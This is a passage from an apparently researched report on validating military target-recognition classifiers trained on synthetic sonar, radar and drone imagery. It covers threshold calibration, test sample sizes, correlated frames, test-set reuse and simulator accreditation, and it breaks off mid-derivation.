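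Thales trained a small network, ResNet-18, in six ways. It reported the area under the precision-recall curve (PR AUC), which measures how well a model ranks targets above clutter and needs no threshold. It also reported F2, which needs one and favours recall:

F2 = 5PR / (4P + R)

Here P is precision and R is recall. The team chose F2 because a missed object would be far worse than a false alarm.

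| Training images | PR AUC, real test | PR AUC, synthetic test | F2, real test | F2, synthetic test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic only | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.98 |
| Synthetic, 11 real cylinders, 1,251 real clutter | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Synthetic, 11 real cylinders, 12 real clutter | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Synthetic, 1,251 altered copies of real cylinders, 1,251 real clutter | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
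| The same with half the synthetic images | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Real only, with the altered copies | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.83 |

The altered copies are real cylinder images that the team rotated, flipped or sprinkled with noise.

Thales measures quality by the difference between a model's scores on real and synthetic tests, which should be near zero. The model trained only on synthetic images scored a perfect 1.00 on synthetic tests and 0.72 on real ones. The team concludes that the synthetic cylinders were too easy to tell from the synthetic clutter, so the model learned a simple boundary that does not hold for real sonar images.

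A small difference is poor evidence by itself, however. The model trained only on real images had the smallest PR AUC difference in the table, 0.03, but it scored close to 0.5 on both tests. If half the test images are targets, guessing also scores about 0.5. A model that guesses will show no difference between any two sets of images, so the comparison is useful only when the model does well on at least one of them.

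### A good ranking and a bad threshold

In the table, the model trained only on synthetic data ranked better on real images than the model trained only on real data (0.72 against 0.52), but its F2 was far worse (0.17 against 0.74). The synthetic-to-real gap is therefore −0.20 for ranking and +0.57 for F2.

Part of the answer is that 0.74 is not a good score. If half the images are targets, calling every image a target gives an F2 of 0.83, from a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014) proves that, for a classifier with no information, calling everything positive is the best policy under F1, and the same holds for F2. The real-only model's 0.83 on synthetic images matches the score of this policy. Only one run in the table beats it on real images, with 0.85. The policy would be useless at sea, where it would score 0.005 if one image in 1,000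 showed a cylinder.

The other part is the threshold. An F2 of 0.17 means that the model found about one real cylinder in seven, unless its precision was also very low. For the other five runs, Thales used real validation images to set the threshold for real images. The synthetic-only run had only synthetic validation images, so its threshold apparently came from them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that synthetic cylinders score above 0.9 and synthetic clutter below 0.1. Every threshold in between separates the validation images perfectly, so the developer has no basis for choosing one. If the developer picks 0.5 and real cylinders score between 0.2 and 0.6, most of them fall below the threshold, though they still rank above most real clutter.

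Chance may explain much of the rest. In the runs with unaltered real cylinders, 11 of the 28 went into training, leaving at most 17 for validation and testing combined, so one cylinder changes recall by at least 6 points. As a rough guide to the noise, a model that guesses on 17 targets and 17 clutter images would have an average AUC of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.10. The 0.20 lead in ranking could therefore be due to chance. The drop in F2 from 0.98 to 0.17 is harder to attribute to chance, although the exact figure is unreliable.

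A larger experiment gives stronger evidence that thresholds set on synthetic images are unreliable on real ones. Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada (2026), in *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift*, used a network trained on renderings to estimate a satellite's pose, meaning its position and orientation. Their method returns a set of possible poses, and they set its threshold on further renderings so that the set would contain the true pose 90% of the time. On 9,531 real photographs of a mock-up, it did so 80% of the time in soft light and 66% in harsh light. With a threshold meant to achieve 80%, the figures were 31% and 11%. Sometimes the method returned no pose, which at least warns the operator. But at the 90% setting, it returned a plausible set that excluded the true pose for 8% of the soft-light photographs and 18% of the harsh-light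 ones.

The guarantee behind the method holds only if the images used for setting the threshold come from the same distribution as those in use. Otherwise,

actual coverage ≥ promised coverage − D

where D measures how far the distribution of the model's error scores on the first set differs from that on the second. The scores have to match, and the images need not look alike. When Chenni and colleagues restyled the renderings with a GAN trained on unlabelled real photographs, coverage at the 90% setting rose to about 93%. Their GAN had seen the very conditions it would face in the test, which they call a favourable setting. Thales' synthetic images had also been through a GAN, and the threshold still failed.

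In both cases the threshold was too strict for real targets. Apila (2026), in *On the Use of Synthetic Data for Threshold Calibration in Face Recognition*, found the same problem in a simulated border check. Synthetic faces of different people resembled each other more than real ones do, so thresholds meant to accept 0.1% of false matches accepted far fewer. This did little harm on controlled real photographs, but on everyday ones the threshold from one synthetic set rejected 28% of genuine matches. A threshold set on synthetic images can also be too lenient. In *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026), the best threshold for detecting COVID was 0.24 on real scans and 0.09 on synthetic ones, though the ranking scores hardly differed. Developers therefore cannot correct the problem by always lowering the threshold.

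Apila recommends using real data to set the final threshold. A sonar developer with almost no real images of cylinders could still borrow part of the face-recognition method, which sets the threshold from non-matching pairs alone. Thales had 1,268 real images of clutter, enough to find the score that only 1% of them exceed. Using that score as the threshold would set the false-alarm rate on similar seabeds without any real images of cylinders, but recall would remain unknown.

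Thales concludes that widespread operational use of synthetic data in defence will remain limited until there is a universally accepted, rigorous way to assure it, but Thales develops such methods and so has an interest in that conclusion. The finding that these images fell short is more credible, because it is unflattering and because larger and smaller networks gave comparable results. Thales also advises perfecting synthetic clutter first, since there is plenty of real clutter to check it against, and then adapting the generator to cylinders. Camus and colleagues' radar work counts against relying on that second step, because their GAN could not refine vehicle classes for which it had no real images.

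### Odd images that train good models

Checks on images can also reject useful data. *Domain-randomized deep learning for neuroimage analysis* (2025) describes networks trained on deliberately unrealistic brain scans, which vary far more than real ones. These networks were not always the most accurate, but they held up well on images from different hospitals and avoided the gross errors of simpler methods. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026), a review by Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues from the Dutch and Swedish defence research institutes, covers several methods that heavily distort training images so that a detector relies less on texture and style. Camus and colleagues' radar recipe works the same way. A comparison of image statistics would count all of these deliberate departures from realism as faults.

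Thales accepts the point and uses its statistics as a guide to how synthetic and real images differ, then relies on training runs to test whether the differences matter. Blanford and Williams likewise write that simulated data that a network cannot tell from real data may be sufficient for training but may not be necessary.

*Quantifying Fidelity* (2025) proposes a check that compares which parts of an image drive a model's decision in a real scene and in its synthetic twin, ignoring differences that the model doesn't use. On 2,126 matched pairs of street scenes, the check found discrepancies that comparing the model's outputs had missed. But it needs a real twin for each synthetic image.

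## Whether a test on real images is enough

A tester with enough real images could ignore most of the evidence about synthetic ones. The argument for doing so has three premises:

1. Once developers freeze a model, its errors depend only on the model and the images it receives.
2. Independent real images that represent the intended use measure those errors.
3. Testers can get enough of these images.

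If all three hold, the tester need not ask what the developers trained the model on.

The argument is strong because the tester doesn't need to know what went wrong. If a classifier labelled every real launcher a truck because all its training launchers were renderings, one photograph of a launcher would expose the fault, even if the tester had never heard of shortcut learning. Small tests can reliably find large faults, and many faults caused by synthetic data are large. A classifier that gets half of all real images wrong, as those trained with some of the radar recipes in Camus and colleagues' comparison roughly did, has about one chance in 270 million of labelling all 28 images in an independent sample correctly.

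A frozen network computes the same output from the same pixels whatever its history, but this holds for only one version of the model. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study of AI testing in the US Department of the Air Force, expects fielded models to need regular retraining as conditions change. Each retrained version is a new model whose errors nobody has measured yet.

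### How many images a test needs

If a model's true error rate is p, the chance that it makes no errors on n independent images is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the error rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| Independent images, all labelled correctly | Highest error rate they leave open, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 28 | 10% |
| 299 | 1% |
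| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Thales had 28 real images of sonar cylinders for training and testing together, so even a model that got all 28 right could have had a true miss rate of one in ten.

These counts assume the model makes no errors. If it makes one, the tester needs 473 images to show an error rate below 1%, and if it makes two, 628. A model with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the permitted level, has a 78% chance of making at least one error in 299 images and so failing the shorter test.

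Each count also covers only one set of conditions. Suppose a force wants a model to recognise ten vehicle variants on four kinds of terrain in three states of weather. That makes 120 combinations, and showing an error rate below 1% in each takes 120 × 299 = 35,880 images, all classified correctly. Showing a rate below 0.1% takes 359,400. TNO's test set for its 15 vehicle classes had 449 photographs, about 30 per class, not divided by terrain or weather.

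A test of 299 images spread over all the cells is enough to show that the average error rate is below 1%, but the model could still do badly in one cell. A model that gets half the images in one cell wrong and is perfect in the other 119 has an average error rate of 0.4% and a 29% chance of passing the test without an error. If the fighting then takes place in that cell, half of the model's labels will be wrong.

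The false-alarm rate must be even lower, because precision falls when targets are rare. If one vehicle in 1,000 is a target, a model with 95% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate finds 95 targets among 100,000 vehicles and raises 999 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in eleven is right. Accuracy would hide this problem, because a model that never raised an alarm would be right about 99.9% of these vehicles. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) point out the same problem with accuracy for medical images in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*.

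The false-alarm rate has to fall to about 0.095% for half the alarms to be right, and to about 0.011% for nine in ten to be right. Showing the lower rate takes roughly 28,000 images of non-targets without a single false alarm. But testers can photograph civilian lorries, buses and farm vehicles in large numbers, at least in places that friendly sensors can reach. It is therefore much more plausible that enough real images exist to measure false alarms than to measure misses, which requires images of real targets.

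### Why video frames are not independent

Video does not solve the shortage of real images. A drone that circles one parked launcher for five minutes at 30 frames a second records 9,000 images, but they all show the same vehicle, under the same camouflage, on the same ground and in the same weather. If the model misses the launcher in one frame, it will probably miss it in the next.

*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) approximates the information in k correlated frames as that of k/(2τ) independent observations, where τ is roughly the number of frames over which the correlation fades. If the model's errors stay correlated for about 10 seconds, or 300 frames, then 9,000 frames contain about as much information as 9,000/600 = 15 independent observations.

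For images that come in groups, such as several frames from each of many flights, survey statisticians use a similar correction:

effective number = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here n is the total number of images, m is the number in each group, and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same group. *Beyond the Performance Illusion* (Patil, Jain and Krishnan, 2026) reports that VisDrone, a public benchmark for detecting objects from drones, has 10,209 images from 288 videos, or about 35 per video. If ρ were 0.5 (an invented value), those images would be worth about 560 independent ones. If ρ were 1, they would be worth 288.

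The effective number also depends on what the tester wants to estimate. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) reports an experiment on documents in which the same 1,000 rows were equivalent to about 217 independent rows for estimating the median and 621 for estimating the 95th percentile. According to the paper, the correction approximates the variance, and the corrected number cannot simply replace n in a guarantee. A cautious tester would therefore count separate encounters with a vehicle, but 299 of those are hard to collect for a launcher that an adversary has few of and keeps hidden.

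Test images also have to be independent of the training images. If a developer divides video frames at random, neighbouring frames end up in both sets, and the model can score well by memorising the scene. Patil and colleagues found many near-duplicates across a random split of VisDrone and cut them by 98.5% by keeping similar scenes together. In *A geometric and deep learning reproducible pipeline for monitoring floating anthropogenic debris* (2025), a detector of river litter scored an mAP of 0.672 with a random split and 0.261 with a split that kept near-duplicates in the same set.

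With generated imagery, the overlap between training and test data can be indirect. A developer might tune a diffusion model, as the TNO team did, on real photographs that later appear in the test. The detector would then have learned from those photographs through the generator, even though none of them would be on its list of training images. A tester can rule this out by also inspecting the generator's training data, or by collecting new images after the developers freeze the model. New images of the same vehicle at the same site would still be too similar to the training images.

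### Whether the images represent the intended use

Real test images can be just as unrepresentative as synthetic ones. For example, MSTAR's backgrounds repeat, and *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) measured how much this helps a network identify vehicles. A network trained on real MSTAR images scored 99.1% on the standard real test. Shaya then blanked out the vehicle in every training and test image, leaving only a 16-pixel border of ground. The network still named the vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, against 10% for guessing. Radar researchers have known about this flaw since at least 2004.

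A newer set of real radar images, ATRNet-STAR, covers 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene. Shaya trained networks on the two simplest scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and tested them on a factory area, a city and woodland:

| What the network sees | Held-out images from the training scenes | Images from new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |
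| Ground only | 75.6% | 6.9% |

Guessing would score 2.5%. The ground helped the network in the scenes it had trained on but caused errors elsewhere, so hiding the ground raised accuracy on new scenes by 8 points. The scores in the middle column are probably too high, because a random split can put nearly identical pictures of one vehicle, taken from neighbouring angles, in both the training and test sets. SARATR-X, a network pre-trained on about 180,000 radar images, relied on the ground even more.

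All the training and test images in these experiments were real. The results therefore support the view that the origin of the training images is not decisive, but they undermine the assumption that a test set is good just because its images are real.

Models that score equally well on a test can also perform very differently outside it. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training recipe underspecified if it can produce many models that score alike on held-out data from the training conditions. They trained 50 copies of the ResNet-50 classifier on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which sets arbitrary details such as the network's starting weights. On the standard test the copies averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs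 they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's rank on the standard test barely predicted its rank on the pixelated images.

The team found a similar pattern in ten copies of a model that detects eye disease. The copies' performance varied more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test. Two copies had about equally reliable confidence scores on the four familiar camera types, but the reliability of their scores differed markedly on the new one.

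A test that included the new camera would have measured each copy's errors on it, so underspecification does not refute the argument from real testing. But underspecification does limit what a narrower test can support. If every test image comes from one infrared sensor, the score cannot show which copies will work on the next sensor. Approval also has to apply to one particular set of weights, because retraining with the same recipe can produce a model that behaves differently.

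Even a well-chosen test set covers only past conditions. The National Academies study calls it a certainty that fielded models will meet conditions missing from their training data, and they will probably meet conditions missing from their test data too. In war, some of these new conditions are created deliberately, as with the metal sheds on Russian tanks. An enemy who learned which disguises a particular model misses would have a reason to use them more often, and the model's real error rate would then be higher than the measured one.

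Malware is a rough analogy, because malware writers also change their programs to escape detection. Some researchers turn program files into pictures and classify them with image networks. In *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026), a network trained on malware that had appeared by January 2020 identified 20.6% of later samples correctly, compared with 45.4% when old and new samples were mixed at random. Part of that drop came from removing near-duplicates, so the drop overstates the effect of changes in the malware. In a separate experiment, disguising the programs' code lowered accuracy from 92.8% to 79.2%.

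### Using the same test images again

A test set also loses value when developers use its results to improve the model. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compares two cases in which developers try k models on the same n images. If they choose all the models before seeing any results, the largest gap between a measured and a true error rate is on the order of √(log k / n). If they adjust each model based on earlier results, the gap can be on the order of √(k/n).

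For 20 models, these expressions give 0.08 and 0.21 with TNO's 449 test photographs, and 0.008 and 0.02 with ImageNet's 50,000 test images. Both leave out constant factors, so only the rough scale matters.

Actual overfitting has been much smaller than this worst case. Hundreds of published models have been tested on the same ImageNet images. When researchers built a new test set by the same procedure, scores dropped, but models that scored higher on the original test generally scored higher on the new one. Mania and colleagues attribute the limited overfitting partly to the models' similarity. On average, two ImageNet models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with 62% if their errors had been unrelated, so testing hundreds of them was like testing far fewer independent models.

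ImageNet offers military developers only limited reassurance. Their test sets may be a hundred times smaller, and with 449 images, the score of even a single model that is right three-quarters of the time is uncertain by about 4 percentage points either way. ImageNet also has 1,000 classes, while a model that only separates targets from everything else has two. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) finds that a large number of classes offers some protection against this kind of overfitting.

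The safest course is a fresh test set for each version. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) gives the number of images this takes for T successive versions:

n = T × ln(2T/δ) / (2ε²)

Here ε is the largest permitted difference between measured and true error, and δ is the permitted chance that the difference exceeds ε in any of the T measurements. With ε at 5 percentage points and δ at 5%, testing one version takes about 740 images and testing ten versions takes about 12,000.

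Most developers won't have that many pictures of a rare target, so they need to limit what they learn from each test. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) proposes a mechanism that adds noise to the reported results, which lets analysts safely reuse the same data many more times. A simpler arrangement is for an independent tester to keep the images and report only whether the model passed, though even a string of passes and failures reveals some information about the images. The simulator's developers must not see the images or detailed results either, or information from the real test will get into the synthetic training data, as it did when Camus and colleagues tuned their simulator and when Mital and colleagues edited their 3D models.

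### Estimating errors without labels

Once a model is in use, it processes far more real images than testers can label. If testers could estimate its error rate from the unlabelled images alone, they would need far fewer labelled ones.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove that no method can, in general, estimate a model's accuracy on new data from unlabelled images. Suppose a model marks 10% of vehicles as launchers in its test region and 20% in a new one. The new region may have twice as many launchers, or it may have a local type of lorry that looks like one. If the images fit both explanations equally well, no calculation on them can show which is right, though the model's error rate is very different in each case. Every method therefore relies on an assumption about what has changed.

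Garg and colleagues' own method estimates a model's error rate on unlabelled images from the model's confidence. They use labelled images to set a confidence threshold, chosen so that the share of images below it equals the model's error rate. The share of unlabelled images below the same threshold is then the estimated error rate. Across a range of photographic benchmarks, the method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

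Estimating error rates from a detector's confidence worked much worse on radar. In *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026) used 71 recordings from a coastal radar in China, made over three days in seas of varying roughness. They trained eight detectors, each on one recording, and estimated each detector's error rate on the other 70. Taking the average confidence at face value gave estimates that were off by 32 points on average, with low and high error rates weighted equally. Garg and colleagues' method was off by 27. Both usually underestimated the error rate, because the detectors stayed confident while making mistakes.

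Zang and colleagues' alternative compares the detector's outputs with the proportion of targets in its training data. Suppose 10% of the training examples were targets, and in rough seas the detector reports "no target" with complete confidence every time. Its average confidence would give an estimated error rate of zero, but the alternative method estimates 10%, because 10% of the answers should have been "target". In the experiment, the better version of this method missed the true error rate by 2 percentage points.

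However, the estimate is right only if targets are as common as they were in training. If the true share in the example were 0.1%, the detector would be wrong 0.1% of the time and the estimate would be a hundred times too high. If the share were 40%, the estimate would be a quarter of the true error rate. The assumption suits a radar watching the same buoys for three days, but the share of launchers among vehicles in a war zone is usually unknown and can change overnight. The assumption also fails if the developers balanced the training set with synthetic targets, because they chose that set's proportions themselves.

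### What knowledge of the training data adds

Real test sets are usually too small to cover every condition that matters, so knowing what the model trained on helps the tester decide which conditions to test.

Shaya's work on radar angles shows the value of knowing which angles the training images cover for each vehicle type. The network learned 40 types from images taken with the radar looking down at 15 and 60 degrees, but the training set had no 60-degree images of ten of the types. On test images at 60 degrees, the network recognised the other 30 types 69% of the time and the ten types 9% of the time. When it was trained without 60-degree images of any type, it recognised the ten 22% of the time. The network seems to have learned that any image taken at 60 degrees must show one of the 30 types, and it labelled 90% of the images of the ten as one of those 30.

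This is the same kind of shortcut as "looks real, so it must be a truck", although every image was real. A tester who did not know about the gap might test only the well-covered types and report that the model was fairly competent at 60 degrees, whereas one with the list of vehicles and angles in the training set would start with the ten affected types. Shaya proposes using the same list in the field by sending an image to an analyst if its angle is far from the nearest training angle for any candidate type.

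A record of how developers made synthetic images can direct a test in the same way:

| What the record shows | What to photograph for the test |
|---|---|
| One class exists only as renderings | Real examples of it beside real vehicles that resemble it |
| The renderer used one engine temperature | Vehicles with cold engines and with hot ones |
| One 3D model stands for each vehicle type | Variants with added armour, fuel drums or sheds |
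| The simulator used one kind of ground | The same vehicle on tarmac, mud and snow |

Suppose a tester can collect 3,000 images for the 120 cells described earlier. Spread evenly, that is 25 per cell, and even a perfect score on 25 images can't rule out an error rate as high as 11%. If the training record shows that the developers had no real images for ten of the cells, the tester can put 299 images into each of those, where a perfect score would show an error rate below 1%. This leaves the other 110 cells almost untested, so it makes sense only if earlier tests on real images cover them. Some images should also go to cells chosen at random, because the training record won't include mistakes the developers failed to notice. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024) mentions a tool, built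 for the Pentagon's operational test office, that helps testers choose test sets covering a domain, though someone must first specify that domain.

Interpreting a test score can also require knowledge of the training data. Models that do better on images like their training data usually do better on unfamiliar images too. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows, for both satellite images and handwritten digits, that this relationship can reverse when many training labels are wrong and the models fit the wrong labels exactly. Generated images are one source of wrong labels. A developer who chose the best of several such models using a test set that resembled the training data could therefore be choosing the worst one for use.

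Finally, a small test leaves enough uncertainty that the tester's prior beliefs still matter. Suppose a model has an error rate of either 1% (good) or 10% (bad), and it labels all 28 test images correctly. The starting probabilities in this example are invented. If the tester had thought good and bad equally likely, the chance that the model is bad falls to 6%. If the tester had put that chance at 90%, because the model was trained only on renderings of a vehicle that no friendly sensor has recorded, it falls only to 38%. After 299 images without an error, the chance is negligible in both cases, and the origin of the training data no longer affects the conclusion for the conditions those images cover.

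## Tests run on synthetic images

A simulator as fast as Salsa could produce 35,880 images of a rare target, covering 120 combinations of variant, terrain and weather, in about 15 minutes. Nobody is likely to collect that many real ones. The US Department of Defense manual *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (DoDM 5000.102, 2024) lists other reasons to simulate. Testers may not have a real example of the threat or target, and some scenarios are too large or too dangerous to stage.

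The main danger is a common-cause failure, in which the same error affects both the training images and the test. For example, one renderer might give a hull the wrong temperature in both. Using ten times as many test images would make the score more precise without correcting this error. More samples reduce random error but not systematic error, so the DoD manual has testers report both kinds of uncertainty.

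### What a same-source test can hide

*A Synthetic-Driven Vision System for Assembly Step Recognition* (2026) describes an object detector trained only on synthetic images. It found 98.5% of the objects in held-out synthetic images but only 75.5% of those in 53,569 real images, so it missed about one real object in four. Precision fell only from 99.5% to 97.4%, so a user who saw only the detections would have noticed little difference. The real images had no bounding boxes, so the two recall figures aren't strictly comparable, but that is unlikely to explain a difference of 23 points.

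A same-source test can also lead developers to choose the wrong generator. Adamkiewicz and colleagues compared thirteen generators, and the three whose classifiers did best on new images from the same generator (98% to 99%) did worst on photographs (10% to 15%). Object detection followed the same pattern. On new images from its own generator, the detector trained on Qwen-Image had an mAP of 69.5%, against 25.5% for the one trained on Stable Diffusion 1.5, but the Qwen-Image detector did far worse on photographs.

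*When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk, 2026) shows that a larger synthetic test cannot establish that a network works on real images. If some rule separates every real image from every synthetic one, a sufficiently flexible network can be right on all the synthetic images and wrong on all the real ones, and nothing computed from synthetic images distinguishes that network from a good one.

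They also built a network close to this worst case. They captioned photographs of four kinds of big cat and four kinds of bear, and used four modern generators to make new pictures from the captions. Then they trained a network on the generated pictures with correct labels and on the photographs with wrong ones. Its error rate was about 0.5% on generated pictures and 99.25% on photographs.

Ordinary training would almost certainly never produce such a network. When Odunlami and colleagues trained 90 network designs on generated pictures alone, the designs with lower error on generated pictures usually had lower error on photographs too. For Qwen-Image, error on generated pictures accounted for 92% of the variation in error on photographs (r² = 0.92). This is compatible with Adamkiewicz and colleagues' result, because a synthetic test may be able to rank networks trained on one generator's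 pictures but not the generators themselves. The correlation also doesn't show how much worse the networks do on photographs. If every network's real error were ten times its synthetic error, the two would still correlate perfectly.

Tests on synthetic images can put an upper bound on the extra error on real images if neither the classifier's score nor the true label can change abruptly between similar images. Suppose the sign of the score f decides the class, and f changes by at most L per unit of distance between images. Every image closer than |f|/L to a synthetic image then gets the same label as that image, where f is the synthetic image's score. With a matching condition on the true label, the extra error on real images is at most the share of them that lie too far from any correctly classified synthetic image. Deep networks usually have a very large L, which makes this distance tiny,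 and estimating the share of real images beyond it requires real images.

### Degrees of independence

Testers can reduce the risk of a common-cause failure by making the test images differently from the training images. How much this helps depends on what the two sets still share:

| Source of the test images | Faults the test can expose | Faults it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Same renderer and 3D models | Failed training, memorised images | Every fault in the renderer or the 3D models |
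| Different renderer, same 3D models | Artifacts and physics shortcuts of one renderer | Wrong shapes, missing variants, missing look-alikes |
| Different renderer, 3D models and team | One team's modelling mistakes | Errors in reference photographs that both teams used, and anything neither team knew |
| Real images | Any fault that matters in the conditions photographed | Faults that matter only in other conditions |

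The radar simulators MOCEM and Salsa illustrate the second row. Testing a classifier on images from one simulator after training it on images from the other could reveal some errors, but it could not reveal that a hull is too long in the 3D models both simulators use.

Renderers built by separate teams can also share faults. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of two renderers has a 10% chance of a fault that would mislead a classifier. If the faults are unrelated, the chance that both renderers are faulty is 1%. If half of these faults come from a few parade photographs that both teams used, the chance that both renderers have the same fault is 5%, however carefully each team writes its code. For a little-known target, a second source of intelligence about the vehicle is therefore probably more useful than a second rendering engine.

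### Studies of synthetic test sets

A synthetic test set can mislead even when no model has trained on synthetic images. Zhi, Du and colleagues (2026) compared real and synthetic drone images as tests of existing models in *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?* One test was finding debris on roads. The team used an image generator to add debris to frames from real drone videos, rejected poor results and drew the bounding boxes by hand. In the other test, detectors trained on the VisDrone benchmark had to find vehicles and pedestrians in generated scenes.

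| Task and score | Model | Real images | Synthetic images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road debris (F1) | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 74.2% | 66.7% |
| | Qwen3-VL-8B | 54.2% | 44.3% |
| | LocateAnything-3B | 51.8% | 39.5% |
| | Rex-Omni | 46.7% | 26.2% |
| Vehicles and pedestrians (mAP) | Faster R-CNN | 20.5% | 26.4% |
| | RF-DETR | 19.1% | 39.1% |
| | YOLO11m | 19.0% | 31.4% |
| | YOLOv8m | 18.3% | 31.2% |

On debris, every model scored lower on the synthetic images, but the models ranked in the same order. Gemini came first in all 10,000 random resamples of each set. The ranking of the other three was less certain because the real set had only 76 images. Rex-Omni also raised more false alarms on the synthetic images, 10.2 per image compared with 1.9 on the real ones, though it found about as much debris in both sets.

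In detecting vehicles and pedestrians, all four detectors scored higher on the synthetic images than on the real ones, and the detector that scored best on the real images scored worst on the synthetic ones. This evidence is limited because the four real scores lie within 2.2 points of each other, and Zhi and colleagues did not test whether their order could be due to chance. The two sets also show different scenes, since the synthetic one covers situations such as fires, illegal fishing and water rescue. Still, one detector scored 6 points higher on the synthetic set and another scored 20 points higher, so a developer could not estimate real scores by applying a fixed correction to synthetic ones.

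The generated scenes also contained too few small objects. For each of the five kinds of scene, the team found the size below which a quarter of the objects in matching real images fell. In three of the five, about 1% or less of the synthetic objects were that small. A military test set with this fault would leave out most distant vehicles, which are usually the hardest to detect.

Generated images can be easier in other ways. *Dataset Creation for Visual Entailment using Generative AI* (2025) tests models on judging whether a picture supports a sentence. A model trained on real pictures scored higher on the generated test set than on the original one.

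A model can also give the same answer on a real scene and its synthetic copy for different reasons. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, studied 96 real street scenes and copies from ten generators. They ran three fixed models, which predict a steering angle, the drivable area and the lane lines. For each image, they searched for a small pixel change that would shift the model's output by a set amount, and mapped where the change fell. They then compared the maps for each real scene and its copy.

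On 60 more image pairs from scenes that the generators had not trained on, agreement between the outputs was almost unrelated to agreement between the maps, with rank correlations between −0.02 and −0.07. An engineer therefore can't infer from matching outputs that the model uses the same parts of both images, and the outputs may stop matching when conditions change. The maps are an uncertain guide, however, because making them with a different method changed the ranking of the generators for two of the three models.

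### Accrediting a simulator

Under the DoD manual, a simulator must be officially accepted, or accredited, before its results can replace live data in an operational test. The agency running the test first writes an accreditation plan, which sets the performance measures and the uncertainty it will accept for the intended use. The simulator's manager then plans the verification and validation, deciding which outputs to compare with live data, over what range of conditions, and how to collect that data. Testers run live and simulated trials under matching conditions, with sample sizes justified in advance. A new use requires a new review. For major programmes, the Pentagon's director of operational testing can waive the requirement to accredit the simulator before the official runs.

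Under one rule that applies directly to generated imagery, nobody may validate a simulator with the data used to create, fit or train it. If a developer tunes a diffusion model on 24 photographs of a scout car, those photographs can't count as evidence that the model's pictures of scout cars are valid. The rule would also bar using SAMPLE's real radar images to validate its hand-matched 3D models.

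Where live data are missing, DoD allows substitutes such as expert review, comparison with a more detailed simulation, or validation of the simulator part by part. Testers may also extrapolate from physical law if they quantify the uncertainty. For a missile boat that no friendly sensor has recorded, they could check the radar physics on a friendly vessel of similar size, but that would not show what the crew has mounted on the deck. Under DoD's manual, a lack of live data may prevent accreditation altogether.

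The manual applies to simulations that help produce official test results in place of live data. It does not cover a renderer that only makes training images, so a programme could comply fully and still train its classifier on images that nobody has validated.

A simulator's existing accreditation is little help in testing a classifier, because it covers only the outputs that matter for the simulator's original use. A flight trainer has to teach pilots to fly and fight correctly, and a faint lattice in its picture of a tank makes no difference to them, but a classifier can use that lattice as a cue. A missile simulation may predict the flight path to within a metre without producing any image of the target. To accredit either one for testing a classifier, the agency would have to compare the classifier's errors on matched real and simulated images. It should also repeat the comparison for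 each new classifier, since the detectors in Zhi and colleagues' study responded so differently to the same images.

A simulator that is good for training is not necessarily good for testing. Mital and colleagues improved a detector by rendering an anti-aircraft vehicle's engine much darker than it really is. Using the same dark engine in a test would remove the confusion that the test should measure.

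The United Nations' vehicle rules call a similar idea "credibility". Assessors consider what a simulation toolchain can do, how closely its output matches real data, whether its code and data are sound, whether its users have the right skills, and whether it suits the purpose. The UN regulation on driver control assistance systems, which leave the driver responsible, includes principles for this assessment. In June 2026 the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted Regulation No. 185 on automated driving, according to the tracking site GlobalAutoRegs (2026). Manufacturers must ensure that their test environments, including virtual ones, meet strict credibility criteria (UN News, 2026).

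A parallel draft global regulation requires evidence of credibility for track and road tests as well as simulations, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. This is sensible because real tests can also be unrepresentative. Regulators are now considering virtual testing for other vehicle rules. At a May 2026 workshop, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026), they had not yet agreed on how to treat uncertainties, safety margins and levels of credibility.

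### Correcting synthetic tests with a few real ones

A tester who has some real images can use them to measure the synthetic test's error and subtract it. This requires matched scenes, each with a real image and a synthetic copy showing the same vehicle, angle and conditions. Let F be 1 if the model is right on the synthetic image and 0 if it is wrong, and let Y be the same for the real image. Then

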